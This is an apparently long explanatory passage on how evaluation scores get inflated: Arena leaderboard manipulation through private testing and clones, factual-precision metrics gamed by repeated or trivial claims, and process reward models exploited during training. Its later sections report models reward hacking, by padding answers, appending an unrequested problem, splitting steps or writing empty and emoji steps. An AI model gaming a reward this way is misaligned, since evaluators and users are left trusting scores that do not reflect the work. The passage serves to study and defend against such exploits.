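Near-copies also affect how certain a score appears to be. Evaluators often treat a benchmark's questions as a random sample of all the questions they could have asked, and add an error bar to show how much the score might vary with a different sample. The usual formula assumes the questions are independent. That assumption is wrong if, for example, ten questions concern the same text, because a model that misunderstands the text may get most of them wrong.

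Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly. If the questions are independent, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points.

The 95% range is roughly twice that on either side, or 67% to 73%.

Now suppose that the questions come in 100 groups of ten, and that the results of any two questions in the same group have a correlation of 0.3. For groups of m questions with correlation r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

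1 + (m − 1) × r.

The 1 is each question's own variation, and the rest comes from the m − 1 other questions in its group. Here the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the standard error grows by √3.7 to about 2.8 points, and the range becomes roughly 64.5% to 75.5%. The 1,000 questions carry as much information as about 270 independent ones. The first calculation appears to rule out the model reaching 74% on questions of this kind, but the second does not.

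Exact copies are the extreme case. If a benchmark's builder lists each of 1,000 independent questions twice, the standard error given by the usual formula falls from 1.4 to 1.0 points, even though the evaluator has learned nothing more from the copies. Lin and Lin likewise found in a simulation that copying measurements did not change the actual error of the estimates, while adding new independent measurements reduced it.

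Evaluators can correct the error bar without removing any questions by calculating a clustered standard error. They average the model's scores within each group of related questions, then use the variation between these averages to estimate the standard error. If the groups are equal in size, this means dividing the standard deviation of the group averages by the square root of the number of groups. Someone has to decide which questions belong together, and if they overlook a connection between groups, the reported error will still be too small.

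## Entering several versions of one model in a ranking

A developer who cannot change a benchmark's questions may still be able to choose how many models to enter in a ranking. This matters most in arenas, websites that rank AI models by people's votes. The best known is Arena, formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena. A user types a request, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

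### How votes become a ranking

Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for comparing things in pairs. If models A and B have strengths a and b, the probability that a user prefers A is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A program searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to a scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The models don't all have to meet equally often, because the calculation accounts for each opponent's strength.

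The leading models have similar scores. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) give the first-placed model a 58% chance of beating the twentieth. That corresponds to a lead of about 56 points, or roughly 3 points per place.

Each score is also uncertain because it comes from a limited number of votes. If a model's opponents are about as strong as it is, and their scores are precise, the standard error of its score is about 347/√n points after n votes. This is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000, so luck alone can easily move a model several places.

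### Testing many versions and publishing the best

If a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the one with the highest score, that score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. The table shows the expected error for different numbers of versions, assuming independent, normally distributed errors.

| Equally good versions tested | Expected error of the best score, in standard errors | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
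|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how developers used private testing on Arena. They combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. In votes they collected from the site between January and March 2025, they found 27 private versions from Meta, all tested in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, a company that competes on Arena.

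Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of other companies' private versions, so they don't know how much Meta or Google gained. To test the effect, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is statistical noise. The intervals extend about 21 points either side, which implies a standard error of nearly 11 points. With that error, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer can exploit that noise by publishing the higher score, and here the difference was four places in the ranking.

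The two sides also disagreed about a simulation. Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, since testing more versions can only raise the expected maximum. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the more basic objection that the researchers chose the spread of the distribution from which scores are drawn, and this spread determines the result. The simulation also combines the effect of picking a version that is really better with the effect of picking one that was lucky.

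In Arena's own simulation, luck alone adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The simple calculation in the table gives 14. Luck therefore adds far less than 100 points, but 11 points would still move a model up three or four places near the top of the board.

Arena considers the other effect, finding a better version, part of what a benchmark is for. That is reasonable if the developer then releases the version that people voted for. But the version of Llama 4 that did well on Arena was not the one Meta released for general use. In a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Arena now requires developers who publish a score before a model's release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical.

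Singh and colleagues recommended publishing the score of every version tested and limiting each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows any developer to test several unreleased versions if there is capacity, and to withdraw them. Willison objects that this encourages companies to test dozens of models and publish only the best.

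Arena's main safeguard is to collect new votes after the release. Since September 2025 it has labelled a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in. New votes remove the effect of luck, but only gradually if the old votes still count. A score that is 10 points too high after 3,000 votes will on average still be 5 points too high after another 3,000.

### Entering near-identical models openly

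Private testing leaves one entry on the leaderboard, but a developer can also enter several copies of a model, known as clones, and leave them all there. Hays and colleagues study this case, assuming that developers care about the position of their best model.

Suppose ten developers each enter one model and all ten models are equally good, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters five copies, there are 14 models, and that developer's chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%. In general, a developer with k copies among n developers wins with probability k/(k + n − 1), which approaches 1 as k grows.

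Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect, because each copy receives its own votes and so has its own chance of a lucky score. Adding a copy also has a "new competitor" effect, because every other model is now compared with the copy, which can slightly raise or lower the other models' scores. The team proves that, with enough models and votes, the first effect outweighs the second for any model with a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning.

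They then estimated the gain on six of Arena's leaderboards. They treated the scores published on January 1, 2026 as the models' true strengths, added between one and five copies of one model, and drew random votes. They repeated this for every model and recorded the position of its highest-ranked copy.

Adding a single copy of a model raised some models by about 8 places, averaged over the simulation runs, on the boards for coding, expert questions and multi-turn conversations. These boards had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. The gains were much smaller on the main text board, which had more votes per pair. The models that gained most had scores close to those of many others, so a few extra points moved them up many places. The best and worst models gained almost nothing.

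These simulations show what a developer could gain, not that anyone has entered clones for this purpose. It can be hard to say what counts as a clone. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the text board has listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, "high" and "max", as separate competitors since July 2026. Arena also lists versions of ByteDance's image generator Seedream 4 separately because different companies host them. Users may have good reasons to compare such versions, which can differ in cost and quality, but each listing also gives the developer another chance of a high position.

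### Making developers rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, which doesn't require Arena to recognise clones. Each developer submits a ranking of their own models. Arena calculates the scores as usual, but if a model scores higher than one its developer ranked above it, Arena lowers the higher score to match the other.

Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and, before seeing any scores, ranks the first above the second. If the first scores 1230 and the second 1210, nothing changes. If the first scores 1210 and the second 1230, the second's score is lowered to 1210. In both cases the developer's best score is the first copy's score, so entering the second copy gains nothing.

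Only the new-competitor effect remains. In the simulations, the average gain from a clone fell to about zero, although some models still gained up to two places. The final ranking was also closer to the true one, because an honest developer's ranking adds information that the votes lack.

The remedy has three main costs:

- **Mistakes.** If a developer ranks a weak model above a strong one, the strong model's score falls, and no number of votes will correct it. In the simulations, the remedy still improved accuracy unless developers made a great many mistakes.
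- **Reasons to lie.** Suppose a developer's best model is closed and has no chance of coming first overall, while a slightly weaker open model could lead the board for open models. An honest ranking puts the closed model first, but if that model is unlucky, it pulls the open one down with it. The developer may therefore prefer to rank the open model first.
- **Entering one at a time.** If developers can add models later, they can enter a clone, wait for its score, and rank a new clone above all the earlier ones. They can repeat this until one is lucky.

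Hays and colleagues suggest ignoring a developer's ranking once the confidence intervals of two models no longer overlap, so that enough votes can correct a mistake. They also suggest applying the correction separately on each board, which removes the reason to lie but can rank the same two models differently on different boards. Neither change stops developers from entering clones one at a time.

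A simpler option is to put less weight on exact positions. Arena publishes a "rank spread", the range of places a model could occupy given the confidence intervals, and treats models with overlapping ranges as tied. But it still sorts the board by score and gives each model a unique rank, so a clone that scored well by luck appears above equally good models.

### Adding copies of somebody else's model

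A developer may also benefit from copies of an unrelated model. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, use the fact that when every pair of models receives the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry ranking is the same as ranking models by their total wins. Suppose each pair receives 100 votes:

| | A's wins | B's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Against each other | 44 | 56 |
| Against C | 70 | 60 |
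| Total | 114 | 116 |
| Against a copy of C | 70 | 60 |
| New total | 184 | 176 |

B beats A head to head and leads the ranking at first. But A does better than B against C, so adding a copy of C puts A ahead. This could not happen if the Bradley-Terry model described people's preferences exactly and there were no noise, because the stronger of two AI models would then do better against every opponent.

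Fleisig and colleagues tested this on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each model, they looked for the competitor whose copies would help it most, then added ten copies of that competitor. This usually raised the model by 1 to 7 places, and in the most extreme case from 19th to 4th.

These figures may be too high for a live arena. The team copied C's recorded votes along with the model, so a lucky result against C counted eleven times. In a live arena, users would vote on each copy separately, which would average out some of the luck. Arena's main text board also has over 5 million votes, and Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulations needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes.

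Related models can shift a ranking even if nobody intends it. When Fleisig and colleagues removed a whole family of models from a ranking, such as all the Claude models, other models moved by up to 4 places. Removing the same number of votes at random accounted for only part of this movement. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also found that removing one influential model can reorder many others. This matters because arenas regularly retire old models.

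As a defence, Fleisig and colleagues tried giving more weight to wins by models that beat many others. This reduced the largest possible gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places.

### How far this resembles splitting a publication record

In the study of voting, strategic candidacy means entering or leaving an election to change its result. In their 2016 study of merging, Van Bevern and colleagues wrote that if citations are votes by articles for other articles, merging is "somewhat analogous to strategic candidacy". Splitting a merged record is closer to entering clones, because it adds candidates, whereas merging removes them.

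Whether someone is splitting merged records or entering several versions of a model, the person who stands to gain decides how many entries there are, and an extra entry requires no new achievement. But the gains have different causes. Splitting a record reuses existing citations to get more records past a threshold. A developer's best position depends on the highest of several scores, so if Arena gave a clone the same votes as the original, the two would only tie. Clones help only because users judge each one separately, which gives each score a different random error, and the highest score may then exceed the original's.

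An arena can reduce the benefit of entering a clone by collecting more votes per model, which lowers the random error. A citation database has no comparable remedy, and additional citations to both versions of a work can make splitting them more rewarding.

Entering a clone of a public model is also riskier than splitting a merged record. An author can predict the effect of a split and undo it, but a developer can't know how a clone will score, and Arena does not stop a public model's test once it has begun. Private testing removes that risk because the developer sees each version's score before deciding which to release.

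## Factual precision scores

Factual precision is the share of the claims in a text that a chosen source supports. A language model has some control over this score when it writes a long answer, because it can change the number of claims by adding sentences. It has no such control over the number of questions in a benchmark.

### How FActScore works

The best-known score of this kind comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*. Judging whole sentences as true or false was too crude for their purpose, because 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. FActScore instead uses atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. The automatic version has three steps:

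1. A language model breaks the text into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, a program retrieves passages from a source such as Wikipedia, and a second model judges whether they support it.
3. The program divides the number of supported facts by the total number of facts.

A model's overall score is the average over its texts, leaving out any requests it declined to answer.

Min and colleagues first had people check biographies, at about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based Perplexity AI 71.5%. Those systems are now obsolete, but researchers still use the method and its successors to evaluate and train models.

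Every atomic fact has the same weight, and omissions don't affect the score. The models Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B both scored about 40%, although Alpaca's biographies contained about 17 facts on average and Vicuna's about 46. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of facts and the share of refusals alongside the score.

### Repeating a true claim and splitting a compound one

Suppose a model writes a biography that makes six claims, and the source supports three of them, for a score of 50%. The model then adds six paraphrases of one supported claim. The score rises to 75% because the source now supports 9 of 12 claims, but the three unsupported claims remain and the paraphrases add no information.

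This is duplication rather than splitting. To see the effect of splitting, suppose one of the three supported claims is that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. Counting the place and the year as separate claims raises the score from 3/6 to 4/7, or 57%. If the biography had wrongly named Kraków, the combined claim would have been one of the three unsupported claims. Splitting it would also give 4/7, because the year is right. If both the place and the year were wrong, the score would fall to 3/7, or 43%. The higher score in the Kraków case reflects real accuracy, since the model got the year right.

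The scored model has limited control over splitting, because the dividing model should break up a compound sentence however it is phrased, but duplicating claims is easier. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that these programs usually divide a text sentence by sentence, without checking for repeated claims. A biography of Joe Biden that only states ten times that he is human could score 100%.

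Unlike an author who splits a merged record, a model can raise its factual precision score by repeating a single true fact. But anyone who reads the text will notice the repetition.

### High scores for text that says almost nothing

Jiang and colleagues tested how much a model could gain this way. They prompted it for "tautological, trivially true and easily verifiable facts" about a person and allowed it to repeat a fact in different words. The prompts included sample answers in one of two styles. In the uninformative style, an answer about the footballer Adil Rami consists of statements that he exists, can move and has certain abilities. In the repetitive style, twenty sentences all state that Rami plays football.

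The team used the resulting texts to train two models, Mistral 7B and the older and much weaker GPT-2, to write this way when asked for an ordinary biography. The table shows the models' FActScores with and without Core, the team's proposed filter.

| Text | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
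| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the filter, GPT-2's empty sentences scored 28 points higher than Mistral's real biographies. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to output at least one correct fact about the person before repeating it can raise its score.

The gains were smaller where ordinary text already scored well, as expected when scores are averages. On culture and entertainment, uninformative text raised Mistral's score from 81.5% to 88.7%. On medical questions, where the team used a metric that checks claims against web searches, uninformative text made almost no difference (83.4% and 83.6%), but repetitive text scored 87.3%.

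In another experiment, the team damaged good biographies by making about half of their supported claims false, then added sentences from the two trained models. Fewer than ten added sentences were enough for a damaged biography to score higher than the original, but with Core the damaged versions never did.

### How the filter selects claims

Core works between the dividing step and the checking step, and passes on only claims that are informative and don't repeat one another. It has four steps:

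1. **Check each claim against its sentence.** A language model trained to recognise entailment (whether one statement follows from another) tests whether the claim really follows from the passage it came from, since the dividing model can make mistakes.
2. **Compare every pair of claims.** If either claim entails the other, Core may keep at most one of them.
3. **Weight each claim by how informative it is.** The evaluator supplies a list of trivial statements, such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous". A model estimates the probability P that the claim is true given each trivial statement. The weight is −log P for the highest of these probabilities, so a surprising claim gets a large weight. Core drops any claim that follows from a trivial statement.
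4. **Choose the best set.** An integer program, which is an optimisation problem with whole-number choices, selects the claims with the largest total weight.

In the integer program, each claim i has a weight wᵢ and a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if Core keeps the claim and 0 if not. The program maximises

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

under two conditions. For every pair in which one claim entails the other, xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1. And at least a chosen share of the selected claims must have passed the first check. The usual fact-checking model then checks the selected claims, and the score is the share it finds supported.

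In the example with twelve claims, the original claim and its six paraphrases all entail one another, so Core keeps only one of the seven. Three of the six remaining claims are supported, so the score returns to 50%.

The weights matter when claims differ in detail. Jiang and colleagues use the example of the astronaut Michael Collins. The claim that he was the command module pilot of Apollo 11 entails that he was a command module pilot, which entails that he was a pilot. Core can keep only one of these three claims. If their probabilities are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.05, their weights are about 6.9, 6.2 and 3.0 (using natural logarithms), so Core keeps the most specific claim.

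The weights also counter hedging. A model that doesn't know how a coin landed could write that it landed heads and tails. If the two claims are checked separately, one is true and the score is 50%. Each has a probability of 1/2 and a weight of 0.7, so together they weigh 1.4. The combined claim is nearly impossible, so it weighs much more than that. Core therefore keeps the combined claim instead of the two separate ones, and because it is false, the score is 0.

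If two claims are independent, the weight of the compound claim equals the sum of their weights, because −log(pq) = −log p − log q. Splitting a compound claim into independent parts therefore leaves the total weight unchanged, as a proportional score requires. But Core uses the weights only to select claims and then counts each selected claim once, so splitting a supported claim this way could still raise the score.

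The filter also penalizes honest text, lowering the score of Mistral's ordinary medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. It doesn't catch everything, since uninformative text about geography still scored 53.7%. Its results depend heavily on the list of trivial statements, which someone has to write for each subject or have a model generate. The choice of entailment model seems to matter less, since three different ones gave scores with correlations of at least 0.98. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that Core stops every kind of manipulation.

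### What counts as one claim

Counting only unique claims still requires rules about what a claim is. *TriQua* (2026) instructs the model that splits text into claims to skip pure advice but treat a reported opinion as a fact. "Critics described the movie as thrilling" becomes the claim that critics expressed a positive view. The model being scored could therefore collect easily verified claims by reporting what other people think. In medicine, leaving out advice would remove much of what patients want to know. But *MedScore* (2025) notes that a sentence such as "Take ibuprofen for your pain" is hard to verify because reference works don't phrase their information that way.

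The division alone changes a score less than one might expect. Jiang and colleagues also scored the biographies using instructions that divide text into smaller claims, keeping the rest of FActScore the same. The score for the ordinary biographies went from 54.0% to 53.9%, and the score for the uninformative ones fell from 83.0% to 75.9%.

The model that checks the claims can have a larger effect. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) compares three versions of the method on the same texts. GPT-4 scored 73.1% in one original version and 59.9% in the other, which used the same dividing model but checked claims differently. It scored 50.1% when Lage and Ostermann replaced both models with openly available ones. They report that the ranking of ten models stayed the same. The ranking did match that of the first original version, but in the second, ChatGPT was half a point ahead of GPT-4.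 The scores still had correlations above 0.99, so changing the version can shift a score by more than 20 points and leave the ranking almost intact.

Smaller claims aren't always easier to check. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites several studies in which the effect of dividing claims varied with the length of the text and the strength of the checking model. A fragment may also lose the context that gives it meaning. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes this problem in a method that divides every claim into the same six slots, even when a claim is too short to fill them. One remedy it tests is rechecking each piece with the full claim as context.

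Evaluators could also avoid dividing the text. *VeriFastScore* (2025) gives MiniCheck, a small model that judges whole sentences, as an example of this approach. But *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) found that MiniCheck scores can be inflated in a different way. In one hand-picked case, adding the meaningless fragment "the document discusses" to a summary raised its score from 0.005 to 0.49. Across several specialised metrics, adding stock phrases to summaries typically raised scores by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting real errors did. Scores were much harder to inflate when a general language model, GPT-4o-mini, was prompted to rate a summary's consistency with its source, but its ratings were sometimes based on information from its training instead of the source.

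### Length penalties and recall

Because precision ignores omissions, a model can score 100% with a single safe claim. To discourage this, FActScore's software has a length penalty that by default lowers the score of any text with fewer than ten facts, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. But the penalty creates another way to raise a score through repetition. In the earlier example, the text with six claims incurs the penalty, and adding the six paraphrases removes it.

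Other metrics add a recall term, which measures how much of the expected content an answer contains. Recall at K is the number of supported claims divided by K, the number of supported claims that evaluators expect from a complete answer. F1 at K combines precision P and recall R into a single score:

2PR / (P + R).

The result is high only if both are high. The table uses K = 12 and limits recall to 100%.

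| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim, supported | 100% | 8% | 15% |
| Six claims, three supported | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| The same six claims and six paraphrases of a supported one | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Twelve different claims, nine supported | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The recall term penalizes the one-claim answer, but it also increases the gain from duplicating claims. The paraphrases raise precision by half and more than double F1, and they give the repetitive answer the same score as one with nine different true claims. Removing duplicates before scoring would return the repetitive answer's F1 to 33%, so a recall term and a filter like Core work better together than alone.

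The choice of K is also a problem. In VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that checks claims with Google Search, K is the median number of claims extracted from the answers in a dataset. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, call this constant "semi-arbitrary" and prefer to report the number of supported claims directly. Using one value of K for a whole dataset also sets the same target for an answer about an obscure person as for one about a famous person.

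A more thorough solution is to set the units before the model writes anything. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes GAMUT, a benchmark with a list of checks for each question. Within each level of importance, a check adds 1 point if the answer meets it, half a point if the answer partly meets it, and nothing if the content is missing. A contradiction subtracts 2 points. The total is then divided by the number of checks, with each contradicted check counted twice. An answer that meets six of ten checks and omits the other four scores 6/10, or 0.60. If it contradicts one of those four instead of omitting it, the score falls to (6 − 2)/(6 + 3 + 2), or 0.36.

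Repeating a fact can't raise this score, because each check counts once. The weights of the levels are also fixed, so a long list of minor checks can't outweigh a few essential ones. But somebody has to write a good list of checks for every question, and false statements about anything the list doesn't cover don't affect the score.

### True claims in a misleading text

A text can also mislead readers when every claim in it passes the fact check. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked a version of Llama 2 for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football figure. The biography gave the swimmer's year of birth, 1936, and the football figure's year of death, 1970. Wikipedia supports each claim for one of the two men, so the text scored 100%, but it describes a person who never existed.

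Their remedy, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the whole group against that page alone. Chiang and Lee had people apply both scores to 300 texts about ambiguous names. Switching from FActScore to D-FActScore lowered ChatGPT's score from 98.3% to 92.1%. Llama's fell from 94.8% to 78.4%, which put it behind a third model, Tulu, whose score fell from 91.9% to 83.2%.

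Splitting a sentence can also inflate its score by removing a false link between true facts. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but one doesn't cause the other. The sentence scores 0% if the evaluator treats it as one claim, but 100% if a program splits it into the two facts and drops the "because". D-FActScore doesn't address false links of this kind.

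A compound claim can be false even when all its parts are true. Splitting such a claim raises the factual precision score by removing the error. Nothing similar happens to a publication record under unionCite, where a merged record always has at least as many citations as any version in it.

### What models learn from factuality rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A model can therefore learn to exploit a score without anyone asking it to.

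Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards based on VeriScore. They then measured its precision on six sets of questions and used GPT-4o to judge whether the trained model's answers were better than the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
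| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Much of the improvement was real. With the precision reward alone, the number of unsupported claims per answer fell from 22.1 to 10.1. But some of the new claims were padding that had little to do with the question, and rewarding the number of supported claims made this worse. In an early experiment, a model answered a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes with one sentence about him and many correct facts about immigration law. A model earned the relevance reward when a judge preferred its answer to the original model's. This reward largely solved the problem, but the padding returned when the researchers gave more weight to the number of claims.

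Chen and colleagues also warn that rewarding precision alone leads to much shorter answers, yet the number of supported claims rose in this experiment. The reward formula may partly explain this. The reward was F/(T + 1) for F supported claims out of T, so one out of one scored 1/2 and nine out of nine scored 9/10. This gave the model a small incentive to write more.

An all-or-nothing reward had the opposite effect in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which gave the main reward only if every claim in an answer had support. On biographies, the share of correct claims by the model Qwen3-4B rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, while the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0. The trained model also declined to answer about 30% of the questions. Wang and colleagues describe overly brief, uninformative answers as a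 common form of reward hacking in their experiments, though declining is often better than inventing facts. When the researchers also rewarded the number of claims, the answers became longer but less accurate than with the other rewards they tried.

These results fit the incentives in the scoring rules. A model can raise an average score by adding easy claims and an all-or-nothing score by leaving out doubtful ones. Neither team reports a model that learned on its own to paraphrase one fact over and over. The models in the Core experiments did so because researchers had trained them on examples, and Wang and colleagues deducted points for meaningless repetition. There is good evidence that training on factuality scores can teach models to pad or shorten their answers, but not yet that it teaches them to duplicate claims.

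Training a model to prefer short answers doesn't reliably make it more accurate either. In *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025), a model trained to prefer the shortest of several answers made very few claims and still had poor precision. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead rewards both precision and recall, measuring recall against a checklist of facts that the original model already knows. This rewards the model for covering those facts without pushing it to guess at others.

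## Rewards for reasoning steps

The closest parallel to splitting a merged record is in training language models to solve problems step by step. The model determines where each step ends, much as an author decides which versions of a work share a record. It can exploit this without planning to, because training reinforces whatever division scores well.

### Training with a process reward model

The simplest reward for a maths solution depends only on the final answer, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is hard to cheat but requires problems with known answers. It also gives a 20-step solution a single number, which doesn't show where the solution went wrong.

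A process reward model scores every step instead. It is usually a second language model trained on examples of correct and incorrect steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists dense feedback as a strength of this approach. Its weaknesses are the cost of labelling steps and its vulnerability to reward hacking, in which the model being trained raises its reward without doing the task better.

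A program must locate the reasoning steps before it can score them. Often the model marks them, for example with a tag before and after each step. The model can then produce more steps without doing more mathematics. Whether this raises its reward depends on how the designer combines the step scores.

### How an average led to more steps

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a process reward model without an answer key. One language model wrote several solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a larger one checked each solution 16 times. The team used the majority verdict on each step as that step's label. The process reward model that worked best for training writes an explanation for each step, marks the step as correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes or no for the whole solution.

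They then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths. One of the rewards they tried was

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × v,

where k of the n steps are correct, and v is 1 if the final verdict is yes and 0 if it is no.

Suppose four of a solution's five steps are correct, so the share of correct steps is 4/5, or 0.80. If the model splits each correct step into four and leaves the wrong one whole, the share rises to 16/17, or 0.94. If the final verdict is no, the reward rises from 0.32 to about 0.38.

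This gain can affect training even though it is small compared with the 0.6 that a yes is worth, because the training method compares 16 solutions to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 solutions fail, eight with a reward of 0.32 and eight with 0.38. The first eight then get −1 and the others +1. If rewards were 0 for wrong solutions and 1 for right ones, a group with eight of each would get the same values. On problems that the model always fails, splitting steps can therefore earn as much credit as solving the problem would.

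The average number of steps rose steadily during training, which Rahman and colleagues call step inflation. In their example, a problem about number bases, the model took 19 steps after 80 rounds of training and 39 after 270. The longer solution opens with remarks, for example about needing to understand the problem, and spreads simple conversions over several steps. Both solutions reach the right answer, 70.

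All 19 steps of the shorter solution appear to be correct, so splitting them could not have raised the share of correct steps above 100%. The longer solution even contains a mistake: it lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 before ruling it out. The model apparently carried its habit of splitting steps over to problems where it gained nothing.

The table compares this reward with three others based on the same process reward model, and with a reward for matching the known answer. Accuracy is the average over three maths tests.

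| Reward | How the model exploited it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict only | Added a different problem that it could solve | 41.13% |
| Final verdict and share of correct steps | Wrote more steps | Lowest of the four |
| Selective Advantage | Wrote more steps | 44.0% |
| Global Step-Reward | Wrote a single step | 41.19% |
| Known answer | None reported | 38% |

Selective Advantage applies the final verdict only to steps whose own marks agree with it. Training reinforces only the steps marked correct in a solution that does better than the group's average, and discourages only the steps marked incorrect in a worse one. This reward doesn't include the proportion of correct steps, yet the number of steps grew even more. According to Rahman and colleagues, the process reward model performed poorly on long solutions and marked few of their steps as incorrect, so the selection had almost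 no effect.

The first exploit in the table is padding. One problem asked how many minutes a walk takes, including a coffee stop. The model answered 2.5 instead of 204, then added an unrequested problem in which it multiplied a matrix by a number. The process reward model scored the second problem and gave the full reward of 1.0. Accuracy fell to nearly zero in such runs. Rahman and colleagues prevented this with format rules that give a solution no reward unless it has exactly one answer section, one boxed result and no text after the answer.

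They also mention step penalties against the other exploits but give no formula for them. Selective Advantage's 44.0% accuracy probably comes from a run with such a penalty. Its lead over the verdict-only reward is also less certain than it looks, because two of the three tests have only 30 problems each, and solving two or three more of those 60 problems would account for the whole difference.

The verdict-only reward beat the known-answer reward by about 3 points without counting steps. The process reward model still checks every step before its verdict, so a designer can benefit from checking individual steps without making the number of steps part of the reward.

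### How other rewards led to a single step

Under Global Step-Reward, 80% of the training signal comes from the final verdict and 20% from the steps. In a solution with K steps, each correct step earns 1/K and each incorrect step loses 1/K. The step rewards for a fully correct solution therefore add up to 1, whether it has one step or ten.

The division into steps starts to matter when the training method subtracts an average. It calculates the average reward μ of all steps in all 16 solutions and subtracts it from every step, which leaves a correct solution with

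1 − K × μ.

If μ is 0.1, a one-step solution keeps 0.9 and a ten-step solution keeps nothing. Without a penalty, the model learned to put its entire solution between one pair of step tags.

Cheng and colleagues found the same bias when they tried a different method, subtracting from each step's reward the average reward per step of the other solutions to the same problem. If that average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a total reward of 0.5, a one-step solution keeps 0.4 and a five-step solution keeps nothing. Their model ended up writing one very long step, which defeats the purpose of checking a solution step by step. Calculating the average per token (a word or piece of a word) removed the advantage of having fewer steps.

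An author can work out from a profile's citation counts whether splitting or merging records will raise the h-index. With step rewards, whether splitting or merging steps raises the total may depend on a detail of the training method unrelated to the quality of the solution, and a designer may notice this only after the model has learned to exploit it.

### Why adding up step scores fails

Summing the step scores most directly rewards writing more steps, because the total has no upper limit if every acceptable step earns a positive score.

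Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added such a sum to the reward for a right answer. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, their model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98 and 0.96 although they contain no mathematics. Later steps were a single word or an emoji. Each scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but the whole solution received 146 points, compared with 5 for a right answer in the team's main experiments.

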